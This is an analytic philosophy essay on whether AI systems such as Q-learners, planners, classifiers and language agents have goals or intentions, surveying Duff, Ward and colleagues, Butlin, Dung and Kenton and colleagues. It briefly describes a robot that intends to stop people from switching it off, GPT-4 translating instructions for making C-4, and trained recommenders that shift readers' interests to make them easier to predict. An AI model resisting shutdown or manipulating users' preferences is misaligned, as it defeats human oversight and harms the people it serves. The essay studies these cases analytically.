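Ashton and Franklin examine a standard from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Under this standard, someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The standard does not mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an agent directly rewarded for X could be said to want it. During training, the agent became more likely to take actions that made X more likely, and they suggest that this could stand in for the belief and for acting on it. They then concede, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too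 far."

They probably are. The learner at the lever stores a value of 1 for pressing, and it would store the same value if pressing had brought water. Nothing in the learner connects pressing with food in particular, so it is hard to see how it believes that pressing brings food. The 16 useless presses also cast doubt on whether the learner meets the other conditions. If it desires whatever currently earns reward, it no longer wants the food, yet it keeps pressing. If its desires lie in its stored values, it still wants something, but nothing in those values identifies food as what it wants.

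In another formulation, which does not rely on belief, Duff says that an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin propose applying this to agents that estimate future reward, by checking whether an outcome would disappoint them. A learner that expects a reward of 1 and gets 0 registers an error of −1. But if the experimenter replaced the food with water that earned the same reward, the error would be zero. The learner can be disappointed only about the reward, so at most this test shows that it intends to get reward. A frozen policy that no longer computes errors can't be disappointed.

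The comparison between model-free learning and human habit is also weaker than it looks. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, even if not on this occasion. Someone who drives to work on autopilot, for example, once decided to drive there. A model-free learner never made such a decision, so its habits don't meet Schlosser's condition.

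So Ashton and Franklin have a good case that an agent can intend something without planning it at the time, but a much weaker case that model-free agents intend things. They come close to saying this when they suggest that such agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. The training environment contains the link between pressing and food that the stored value leaves out. But on that view, one could no longer find an intention to get food by examining the agent alone.

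### If the outcome were secured anyway

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition of intention that engineers can apply to machine-learning systems. In its simplest form, an agent that takes action a intends to cause an outcome o if there is another action a′ that would be just as good for the agent, provided that a′ were also guaranteed to bring about o. In symbols, with U for expected utility, meaning how good the agent expects things to be on average:

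U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage leaves him 6 better off, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were guaranteed the payout without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, because that would be worth 10 rather than 6, so he intended to get the payout. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed even without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still burn it, so the car's destruction was a side effect.

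The full definition covers people who act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these would be enough alone. If each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 5, giving leaves her 4 better off. Without donating, she would be only 3 better off if she were guaranteed one of the benefits, but 6 better off if she were guaranteed any two. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make not donating at least as good as donating. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intends all three. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, belongs to none of them, because any set that includes it would work just as well without it.

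The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. For the same reason, it intends to stop people from switching it off before it has finished. Nobody can intend an outcome that they believe they can't affect. Intention depends on the agent's own beliefs about the world. If a man on his way to murder his uncle runs over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle, he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

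An observer usually can't see an agent's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition. The observer guarantees the outcome by other means and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version is equivalent to the original for an agent that always finds the best policy after any such intervention and departs from its default only when it gains by doing so. They take the idea of an agent as a system that adapts in this way from Kenton and colleagues.

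At the lever, securing the outcome means delivering food whether or not the rat presses, a form of contingency degradation. Take the earlier learner, with stored values of 1 for pressing and 0.2 for the alternative. The alternative now brings the free food as well, so it is worth 1.2, and a model-based learner given this information would stop pressing. The model-free learner keeps pressing, and this time pressing doesn't lower its stored value, because each press is still followed by food. The learner updates the alternative's value only when it tries the alternative. With a learning rate of 0.1, that value overtakes the value of pressing after 16 tries, which takes about 320 turns if the learner tries the alternative on one turn in twenty. An observer who checks before then will conclude that the learner never intended to get the food, but would conclude that it did after waiting longer.

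### Trying the definition on real systems

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent was trained on the standard game, where the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still carried on to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its behaviour, so it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent was trained with coins in many different places. When the coin was in front of it, it no longer headed for the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin. Checking every combination of outcomes would have been infeasible, so the first agent's result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

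They also tried the definition on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, by adding to the prompt a sentence that guaranteed some outcome. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

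One test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that it may have recognised this from the start and the added words may have made it give more weight to harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

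On either explanation, the added sentence did more than secure an outcome, so it was not an intervention in the strict sense. A sentence in a prompt may also give the model information about the user or the task, which can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The same doubt applies to the more favourable results. Telling the model about an ambulance secures the outcome, but it also leaves the aspirin as the only open question. A few exchanges can't separate these explanations, and Ward and colleagues present the exchanges as demonstrations.

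The tests also don't match the definition, which depends on whether the agent's policy changes. The CoinRun agents and GPT-4 were running with fixed policies, and their behaviour changed because the screen or prompt was different. Ward and colleagues recognise this difficulty for language models and treat a change in the meaning of the output as a change of policy. By that looser standard, a thermostat also intends to warm the room, because it leaves the heating off when sunshine has already warmed it. The strict standard excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes an agent with a frozen policy that runs to the coin wherever it is.

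## Goals that come from a history of learning

Ward and colleagues' tests depend on what a system would do if circumstances changed. Some philosophers look instead at how the system came to behave as it does. One robot might turn left at a junction because a programmer wrote that instruction, and another because turning left was rewarded during its training. On a historical view, only the second robot turns left in order to get something, even if both robots behave identically from now on.

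Fred Dretske, who developed a view of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s, wanted to explain how a thought can cause a movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the difficulty with an example in which he raised his arm to turn on his computer. The arm's movement surely has a neurophysiological explanation, and it is hard to see what that leaves for his reasons to explain.

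Dretske's answer concerns how the connection between the brain state and the movement arose. In Butlin's summary, a system's output counts as an action if an internal state causes it and three things are true:

1. The internal state correlates with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

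Stephen Stich, another philosopher, applies this to a rat that gets food for pressing a bar only when a light is on. Before training, the rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but the state is not connected to pressing until conditioning links them. If the state had occurred at random, pressing in that state would not have reliably brought food, and the rat would not have learned to do it. For Dretske, the state acquires the function of indicating the light through this learning and becomes a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". Neurons still move the paw, but the state's correlation with the light explains why those neurons now drive that movement.

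Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier, would then be an agent. During training, a certain pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Training strengthens the link between this pattern and the label "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions when it labels a picture, yet it doesn't seem to have a goal. Dretske would not have welcomed this result either. He once argued that artificial intelligence could never be genuine, because genuine intelligence must be a product of learning and artificial systems are not.

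A defender of Dretske could accept that AlexNet acts when it labels a picture, but would then have to accept that a spam filter that learned from examples acts too. The word "act" would then no longer separate the systems people call agents from those they don't.

### Actions that pay off later

Butlin keeps Dretske's emphasis on learning but asks more of it. On this revised view, an entity is an agent if and only if:

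1. Which outputs it produces depends, at least in some cases, on its inputs, and learning is part of the process that made this so.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment.

For learning to give an agent goals, the agent has to learn its actions because of what they lead to. Suppose a programmer gives a robot an efficient route through a maze, and the robot also learns to beep when it sees its owner. The robot learns something, and its moves through the maze are useful for what they lead to, but its learning had nothing to do with those results.

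Q-learning meets both conditions, as the earlier game with two doors shows. The right door gave no reward but led to a button that gave 10. The first trip raised the button's estimated value to 5, and the second raised the right door's to 2.25. The learner will go right even if the left door now gives an immediate reward of 2 instead of 1.

These methods are called temporal-difference learning because they compare estimates made at successive times. The result depends on the discount factor, which was 0.9 in that game. If it is zero, the button's estimate still rises to 5 and then 7.5, but the error for the right door is 0 + 0 × 5 − 0 = 0 on every trip. Once this learner has tried both doors, it permanently prefers the left one. It acts on its environment and sees what follows just as the other learner does, but its update rule never passes credit for the 10 back to the right door.

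Butlin also accepts methods that pass credit back differently. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many episodes with a fixed policy, records the total reward that followed each choice, averages these totals and then improves the policy. A single trip through the right door gives a discounted total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This total depends on where the door leads, even though the system never records that. A model-based method called R-Max keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the rewards. Once it has filled in the entries for the door and the button, it looks ahead and calculates the same 9.

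Butlin counts systems that use any of these methods as agents, including DQN, which does not plan. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that model-based systems that search ahead are capable of something one may reasonably call acting for reasons.

### From functions to goals

Butlin explains why a history of this kind should give a system a goal by drawing on the philosophy of biology, where a similar question arises about functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. According to etiological theories, which explain a thing's function by its history, pumping is the function because animals have hearts today thanks to the pumping that earlier hearts did, not the thumping.

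Larry Wright proposed in 1973, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Christopher Boorse gave the counterexample of a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Later theories restricted which histories count. Ruth Millikan used histories of selection to explain what mental representations are about. Nicholas Shea counts both natural selection and learning from feedback, because both build complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome.

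Training a neural network resembles natural selection because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that don't. The weights that detect pandas in AlexNet therefore have a function, just as a heart does.

Butlin holds that a system must receive a particular kind of feedback to have a goal. A reinforcement learner receives a reward and its next input, learns how both depend on its outputs, and uses what it learns to make greater reward more likely. We can then explain why it produces a certain output, as well as why it has a certain feature, by the fact that similar outputs tend to lead to more reward later in the episode. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system interacts with its environment over an episode. When the two-door learner goes right, it succeeds if this leads to the reward of 10 and fails if someone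 has disconnected the button.

The step from function to goal is less secure than the step from learning to function. Attributing success and failure to a whole system does not separate goals from functions, because AlexNet also produces its labels as a whole, and a wrong label is a failure of the whole classifier. The two-door learner differs from AlexNet in that one of its outputs serves a later one. People ordinarily describe this as doing one thing for the sake of another, which is a good reason to call it pursuing a goal. But someone could accept every fact that Butlin cites and still think the learner merely has a more elaborate function than AlexNet. The learner's history also leaves open whether its goal is the reward itself or whatever the reward was meant to track.

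### Learning without later effects

The requirement of instrumental value excludes some systems that do everything in the first three steps of the argument from intervention. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among slot machines with different average payouts. It intervenes by playing them, observes the payouts, and uses what it learns to earn more. Yet Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because no play changes the situation the learner faces next. If that is right, a system can intervene, learn the effects and get more reward without having a goal.

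But a play can also change what the learner knows, which can matter just as much. Suppose one machine always pays 0.5. The other always pays either 1 or 0, with equal chances, and one try will reveal which. The machines are equally good if only one play is left. If ten are left, the familiar machine brings a total of 5. A learner that starts with the other machine can stay with it and earn 10 if it pays 1. If it pays 0, the learner can go back to the familiar machine and earn 4.5 from the remaining nine plays. The average is 7.25. Trying the other machine first is therefore worthwhile because of what the learner can do with the information, even though the machines never change. A learner that explores for this reason seems to have as good a claim to having a goal as the two-door learner, and Butlin's "not generally" may allow for this exception.

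The rat at the lever gives another reason to doubt the exclusion of one-step problems. If an apparatus put the food straight into the rat's mouth, each press would be a one-step problem. The rat might still stop pressing as soon as it no longer wanted the food, and psychologists would take that as evidence that it had been pressing for the food. A short walk to a food tray would add a step, but it is hard to believe that the press has a goal only when that step is included.

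### Later effects without learning

A planner receives a model of its environment from its programmer and works out the best policy. In the two-door game, it would calculate that the right door is worth 9 and go right on its first turn. Butlin says the planner is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. R-Max is an agent, even though it does the same calculation with the same numbers once it has filled in its tables.

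This verdict conflicts with the psychologists' tests. If someone changes the button's worth to zero in the planner's model, the planner goes left at once, whereas DQN has to learn from repeated unrewarded trials. So Butlin's conditions attribute a goal to DQN, which fails the devaluation test, but not to the planner, which passes it. Butlin can answer that a goal, on this view, is a standard set by a system's history, while the devaluation test is meant to reveal what controls the system's choices now. But the test is more useful for predicting what a system will do when its circumstances change.

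According to Butlin, Dennett challenged Dretske on the same point in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), asking why learning must connect the internal state to the behaviour when evolution or a designer could do so equally well. One reply is that allowing these other origins would make too many things agents. A thermostat has a state that indicates a low temperature and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discussed, must have some internal state that varies with the season, because its flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying and prefers the reply that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. Butlin admits that this needs more defence, but grants Dretske the point in order to move on.

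The claim that goals require a history of learning needs more defence. Many spiders spin complicated webs without having learned how. The first threads catch nothing, but they hold up the sticky threads that do, and natural selection has preserved the habit of spinning them for that reason. If selection can ground functions as well as learning can, it is unclear why it couldn't ground goals too. Butlin says in the introduction that a goal requires a history of learning or selection of a particular kind, but mentions only learning in the first of the two conditions.

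### Learning from someone else's actions

Offline learning further challenges the idea that intervening creates goals. Suppose a program applies the Q-learning rule to a record of someone else's two trips through the right door. It will compute the same estimates as the player in the game, 5 for the button and then 2.25 for the door. If engineers then let it play, it will go right. Its outputs are selective because of learning, the learning used information about what each action led to, and the rule has the function of promoting reward over whole episodes. The program therefore seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions, though it made no moves of its own during training.

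One could try to exclude the offline program by appealing to Butlin's general description of the processes that create functions and goals. These processes include outputs from the system that affect the environment, and feedback from the environment that determines which features of the system persist. The offline program had neither during its training. But anyone who makes this argument must explain why the same rule, applied to the same numbers, creates a goal only if the learner opened the door itself. Without such an explanation, sensitivity to instrumental value is what gives a system goals in Butlin's theory, and intervening is just the usual way to acquire that sensitivity.

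### Copies and duplicates

Butlin excludes systems that learn by imitation. Once a reinforcement learner has a good policy, engineers can list what it does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy might go right whenever the original would, but Butlin says that only the original is an agent, because the value of what lies behind the door directly shaped its learning. For the copy, "right" was just the correct answer in the training data, and the button matters only because it influenced how that data was produced.

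The two networks differ in what would count as a mistake. Suppose someone disconnects the button and both still go right. The original has made a mistake, because going right no longer leads to the reward that explains why it goes right. The copy has done what it was trained to do, which is to match the original.

The obvious objection is that this difference never shows up in the networks' behaviour. They might even end up with identical weights, in which case no test of their behaviour or inspection of their workings could reveal which one had the goal. Butlin accepts that agency depends on history as well as present dispositions, and sees this as an advantage. Theories based on what happens inside a system when it acts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output.

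A rival account, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), defines agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of what one's actions would bring about. A planner with a ready-made model would probably qualify, whatever its history. DQN, which stores values and no model, would not qualify, and neither would AlexNet.

Copying raises a further problem for the historical view. Engineers train a network once and then run many copies of it. Butlin's claims concern particular running systems, not algorithms, and a fresh copy has never been trained. Yet it seems strange to say that the original network has goals and its copies don't. A natural reply is that copies inherit the original's history, much as an animal's heart has a function before its first beat. But the network that learned by imitation also owes its behaviour to the original's training. Defenders of the historical view would then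 have to explain why a history can pass from one system to another through a file of weights but not through a file of examples.

Philosophers usually discuss the importance of history with a stranger case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms an exact physical duplicate of a human being. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out, the duplicate would laugh if you tickled it. Many people feel sure it would also have thoughts about the world, but the theories of Dretske, Millikan and others imply that it wouldn't, because its states have no history. The same reasoning implies that the duplicate has no goals in Butlin's sense. It might walk to the fridge, open it and take out a sandwich, but none of this would count as action until it had done some learning of its own.

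Butlin thinks this verdict is correct. It is much harder to accept if goals are supposed to explain and predict behaviour than if having a goal only means being subject to a standard of success with a certain origin. If we assume that the duplicate wants the sandwich, we can predict its next move as well as we could predict anyone else's from the same assumption.

### Predictors that affect their own data

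Butlin also makes a testable claim about supervised learning. Even if the labels AlexNet gave affected which picture came next, Butlin says, AlexNet could not learn to exploit the effect, because its training compares each output only with the correct answer for the current input.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already built tests of nearly this situation. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own data. For example, a program that learns to predict which news stories people will click may also change what they like to read, and some tastes are easier to predict than others.

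In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and it is penalized by the squared error. The best prediction for any single round is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected penalty on the first number from 1 to about 1.25, but it makes the other number perfectly predictable. Programs trained by the ordinary method almost never took advantage of this, as Butlin's claim implies.

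The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5. Each copy still learned only from the correct answers, but a copy that had made its own next round easier was more likely to be in the best fifth and so to be duplicated.

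A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating on the current round, but lowers the reward on the next round by 1. A learner that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round's reward counted and the learners should have defected. A simple reinforcement learner did defect, but learners trained with population-based training often cooperated.

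More surprisingly, Q-learning cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any population, and still with a discount factor of zero. Because the learner mostly repeats its last move, its estimates give extra weight to the reward of 0 that follows repeated cooperation and the reward of −½ that follows repeated defection. This can stop defection from looking better than cooperation, even though defection is better on any single round.

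The researchers then moved each learner to a different copy of the game after every move, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. Cooperation fell almost to the level of the simple learners, which is good evidence that cooperation had been sustained by its effect on later rounds.

These experiments support Butlin's claim about plain supervised learning, but they also show that knowing the learning method isn't enough to tell whether a system will exploit its later effects. The predictors in the first test used supervised learning throughout, and the sensitivity to later effects that they lacked came from the selection process around them. If there is a goal here, it is unclear whether it belongs to a single predictor or to the whole population with its rule for replacing members.

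The Q-learner poses a different problem because its behaviour did not match the function of its learning. Its designers gave it a rule for maximising immediate reward, so by Butlin's second condition its learning did not have the function of promoting reward over whole episodes. Yet it settled on cooperating, as a far-sighted learner would. An observer who saw only the cooperation would probably conclude that it cared about the future.

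Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news service, where showing readers a topic always made them more interested in it. Population-based training produced recommenders that were more accurate than ordinary ones, changed the mix of readers faster and changed readers' interests more. Above 60% accuracy, they also changed readers more than equally accurate ordinary recommenders did. In this simulation, moving recommenders between copies of the service did not work well as a remedy. The simulation was simple and the researchers built the effect on readers into it, so it can't show how often real services behave this way.

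### Language models

In 2022, Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. When such a model writes, each word becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful to choose words for what they allow later. But the model could not learn to do this in training, because the next input came from existing text whatever the model predicted. Translation programs that compare several whole sentences before choosing one aren't agents either, because they pick the most probable sentence rather than the one with the best effect on a later input.

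van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They define agents as systems whose actions and goals always depend on their accessible history, their adaptive repertoire and their environment, and whose actions and goals influence these factors in turn. Their word "accessible" marks a difference from Butlin, for whom a history can matter even if the system keeps no record of it.

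Butlin returned to the subject in *The agency in language agents*. A language agent is a language model with extra software, such as a memory, that lets it act over time. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, one reason to doubt that language agents are agents is that they choose what to do by querying a language model. Butlin's reply, as summarised in the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, is that a system is sensitive to instrumental value if it modifies itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs that serve those goals over several steps.

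Butlin applies this to four kinds of system:

- **A chatbot that has only learned to predict text** is a borderline case. The verdict depends on how systematically it can learn from what is in its prompt.
- **A chatbot with further reinforcement learning from people's ratings**, such as ChatGPT, is an agent at the level of single words or word fragments. The training scored its reply to each prompt, not whole conversations.
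- **Characters in a simulated town**, each run by a language model with a memory and a list of goals, are agents. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.
- **Reflexion**, a system that evaluates its own attempts in order to do better, is clearly an agent.

This standard is broader than the one from 2022 because a system can meet it by changing its notes or its use of the prompt, as well as its weights. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment purely from an expert's records, but within each episode it used the results of its own experiments to choose actions that raised the target variable. It therefore has a better claim to be an agent than the supervised copy did. If it did this systematically enough, passive training can produce an agent, provided that the training teaches the system to learn from its own actions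 later.

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program. The model reads files, changes the code, runs tests and gets a reward if the program works at the end. Opening the right file brings no reward by itself, but it changes the model's next input and makes the repair possible. If the whole attempt gets a single score, the method is close to Monte Carlo control. Such a model straightforwardly meets both of Butlin's original conditions, so it has a goal in his sense. On his view, it remains an agent even after it can no longer learn.

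Training on longer episodes also lets a model learn to do more things as means to an end. If developers score only single replies, a model can learn to choose its opening words for the sake of the rest of the reply, but the training doesn't reward it for influencing what the user writes next. If they score whole conversations, it can learn to ask a question because of the answer it is likely to get.

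Butlin doesn't think a goal of this kind amounts to a desire. According to the slides, he uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, a character whose inner state makes him turn on radios although he sees no value in doing so. For Butlin, a desire has to play a part in practical reasoning, and the system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. The characters in the simulated town don't meet the second requirement, because their designers fixed their goals.

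### Agency in several dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions instead of drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. Goal-directedness means seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbances. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely on learned rather than built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning concerns how far ahead a system can pursue its goals, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, a system that plays video games acts without a prompt but affects only a virtual world, while a plain chatbot waits for a prompt and produces only text.

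Butlin argues that learned sensitivity to instrumental value creates goals. For Dung, this sensitivity is the minimum for planning, and goals in the basic sense require much less. Bacteria have them because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and a chess program has them if attributing goals such as capturing the queen helps to predict its moves. A text predictor has the goal of predicting accurately. Dung also recognises a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, which psychologists test with devaluation. A planner with a ready-made model could therefore score high on goal-directedness and low on autonomy, which describes it better than simply denying that it is an agent.

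The scheme makes the hard cases less troubling, since the supervised copy and the original would have the same basic goals if they behaved the same way. But it also makes goals very common, and reinforcement learning no longer has the special connection to goals that Butlin set out to defend.

Dung wants an account of agency that does not depend on a system's origin, but he follows Butlin in saying that sensitivity to instrumental value must be learned. His reason is that planning requires flexibility, which he explains as the ability to learn what leads to what. But a system can have that ability without having learned anything yet. The duplicate from the swamp would have it from its first moment and could start planning immediately.

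## Goals as adaptation to changed consequences

The duplicate from the swamp has no history, but it may still matter what the duplicate would do if someone moved the sandwiches from the fridge to the cupboard and told it about the move. Kenton and colleagues define agents in terms of such responses, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

This account of goals starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent, which acts because it expects a result it wants. For instance, a firm sets its prices to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew this, it would probably charge a different price. A rock that blocks a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so its fit is an accident.

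We can distinguish aims from side effects in the same way. Warming the air around the car is a side effect of driving, because the driver would make the same trips if engines cooled the air instead.

This definition does not depend on a system's history. The duplicate is an agent from its first moment if it would go to the cupboard. The planner that Butlin excluded because it had learned nothing is also an agent, provided it works out a new policy whenever its model of the world changes. The robot arm that chooses its movements by rolling a die intervenes in its environment but is not an agent, because it would keep choosing them that way whatever their effects.

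### Variables and the rules behind them

To test for adaptation, an experimenter needs to represent a change in what actions do. The example of the mouse on the ice has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't). Kenton and colleagues give each variable a partner, called its mechanism and written with a tilde, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. X̃ is the state of the ice, given by the probability p that the mouse ends up where it meant to go. Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.

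An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Picking up the mouse and putting it on the right-hand square sets X for one trial and leaves the ice as it was. Roughening the ice changes X̃ for every later trial. The mouse can adapt to rougher ice if it has enough trials to discover the change or some other way of knowing about it, but it can't adapt to being picked up, because it has already chosen by then.

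The framework comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) and distinguishes changes made before agents choose their policies from changes made afterwards. In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and an automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not how hard the worker works. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1. Suppose the system hires only graduates, so that a hard worker gains 4 by going. If the firm announces in advance that it will hire nobody, the worker skips university and gets 0. If it stops hiring without warning after the worker graduates, the worker gets −1. The worker wants the same thing in both cases, but only the announced change shows that the worker goes to university to get the job. In practice, some agents may know about a change while others don't, and *Characterising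 Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to these cases.

To find out whether one variable directly affects another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, sets the first to different values and sees whether the second changes. If it changes under at least one setting of the others, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check. Measuring the mouse's decision rule takes longer than measuring its position, because the experimenter has to let the mouse play many rounds until its behaviour settles.

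Outside of agents, mechanisms rarely respond to one another, and much research on causality assumes that they never do. Some countries have more high land than others, for example, but altitude affects temperature the same way in all of them. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, and nobody is choosing anything, the experimenter will find no arrows between mechanisms and therefore no agents. Agents are different because their rules for acting depend on how the rest of the world works.

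### What the mouse wants

The mouse can get the cheese by reaching the side it chose and finding the cheese there, or by slipping to the other side and finding it there. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, its chances are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 here. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4, and a mouse that knows this will go left. So there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃.

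There is also an arrow from X̃ to D̃. If the cheese stays on the right and the ice gets so slippery that p = 0.25, the difference is again −0.4, and the mouse does best to go left and count on slipping. If the ice changes less, to p = 0.6, going right is still better by 0.16, so even a perfectly informed mouse would keep going right. An experimenter who never made the ice slippery enough to change the best choice would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

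The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but presumably it wants the cheese and doesn't care about its position as such. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means with two tests. They call an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ terminal if it passes both:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else. This suggests that W matters for its own sake.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else. This suggests that V was adapting because of what it brings about.

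The experimenter has to make these cuts by changing mechanisms, so that the agent can take them into account.

The experimenter can cut the link from position to cheese by giving the mouse cheese on a random half of the trials, wherever it ends up. The state of the ice then makes no difference to the mouse's chances of getting cheese, so the mouse stops responding to p. The arrow from the ice therefore fails the first test, so position is only a means to getting cheese.

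The arrow from the cheese passes the first test automatically, because the cheese has no effects in the model to cut. For the second test, the experimenter can set p to 0.5, which makes the mouse equally likely to end up on either side whichever way it goes. The difference between right and left is then (2 × 0.5 − 1)(2q − 1) = 0 for every q, and the mouse has no reason to respond when the cheese moves, so the arrow is terminal.

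A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism. If a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism, an agent values the variable for its own sake, at least among the variables in the model. Decisions and values connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The experiments show that D is the decision and cheese is what the mouse values for its own sake, without anyone having to assume beforehand that the mouse was an agent or that it liked cheese.

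### Where learning comes in

Kenton and colleagues also derive these arrows for a learner that plays slot machines. On the first round it chooses a machine and gets a payout, and its policy on the second round depends on both. The payout rule therefore affects the second-round policy through the first-round payout. Leaving the first round's events out of the graph reduces this path to a direct arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Treating the rule and the policy as the same on every round gives a simple graph in which the choice of machine is a decision and the payout is what the learner values.

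Butlin doesn't generally count such learners as agents, but they easily meet this definition. AlexNet seems to meet it too, as long as its training continues. If its trainers decided that "panda" was the wrong answer for pandas, it would learn to give the new answer, and it would stop adapting to such decisions if its answers no longer affected its score. So a system can have a goal by this definition without ever learning to do one thing for the sake of another.

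The slot-machine case also shows that a learner's interventions supply its policy with information about the payout rule. Any other source of that information would work as well. Kenton and colleagues point out, for example, that one can tell a person that an action now has different consequences. Lampinen and colleagues' passively trained network adapted as the definition requires when it encountered new causal links. It had to intervene to find them, but a planner that receives an updated model adapts without intervening.

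### What the guarantee assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions their procedure always gives the right answer. It identifies every decision and everything that an agent values, assigns them to the right agents and adds nothing that isn't there. The assumptions are:

1. **Separate agents have separate concerns.** Each agent has at least one decision that leads to something it values, and no two agents' decisions and values are linked. This excludes teams that share an aim.
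2. **Every agent responds perfectly.** Whatever the experimenter changes, each agent finds its best policy, given what the other agents do. Real agents miss changes, learn slowly and make mistakes.
3. **Agents break ties consistently.** If two policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one. A learner whose choice no longer matters may instead drift towards whichever option happened to do better during training, and the experimenter could mistake the drift for a response.
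4. **Only decisions adapt in this way.** No other variable has a mechanism with a terminal arrow leading into it.
5. **The experimenter can rewire anything.** For each variable, the experimenter can impose any rule for how it depends on its direct causes. In a computer simulation this may be easy, but nobody can do it to a company or a government.

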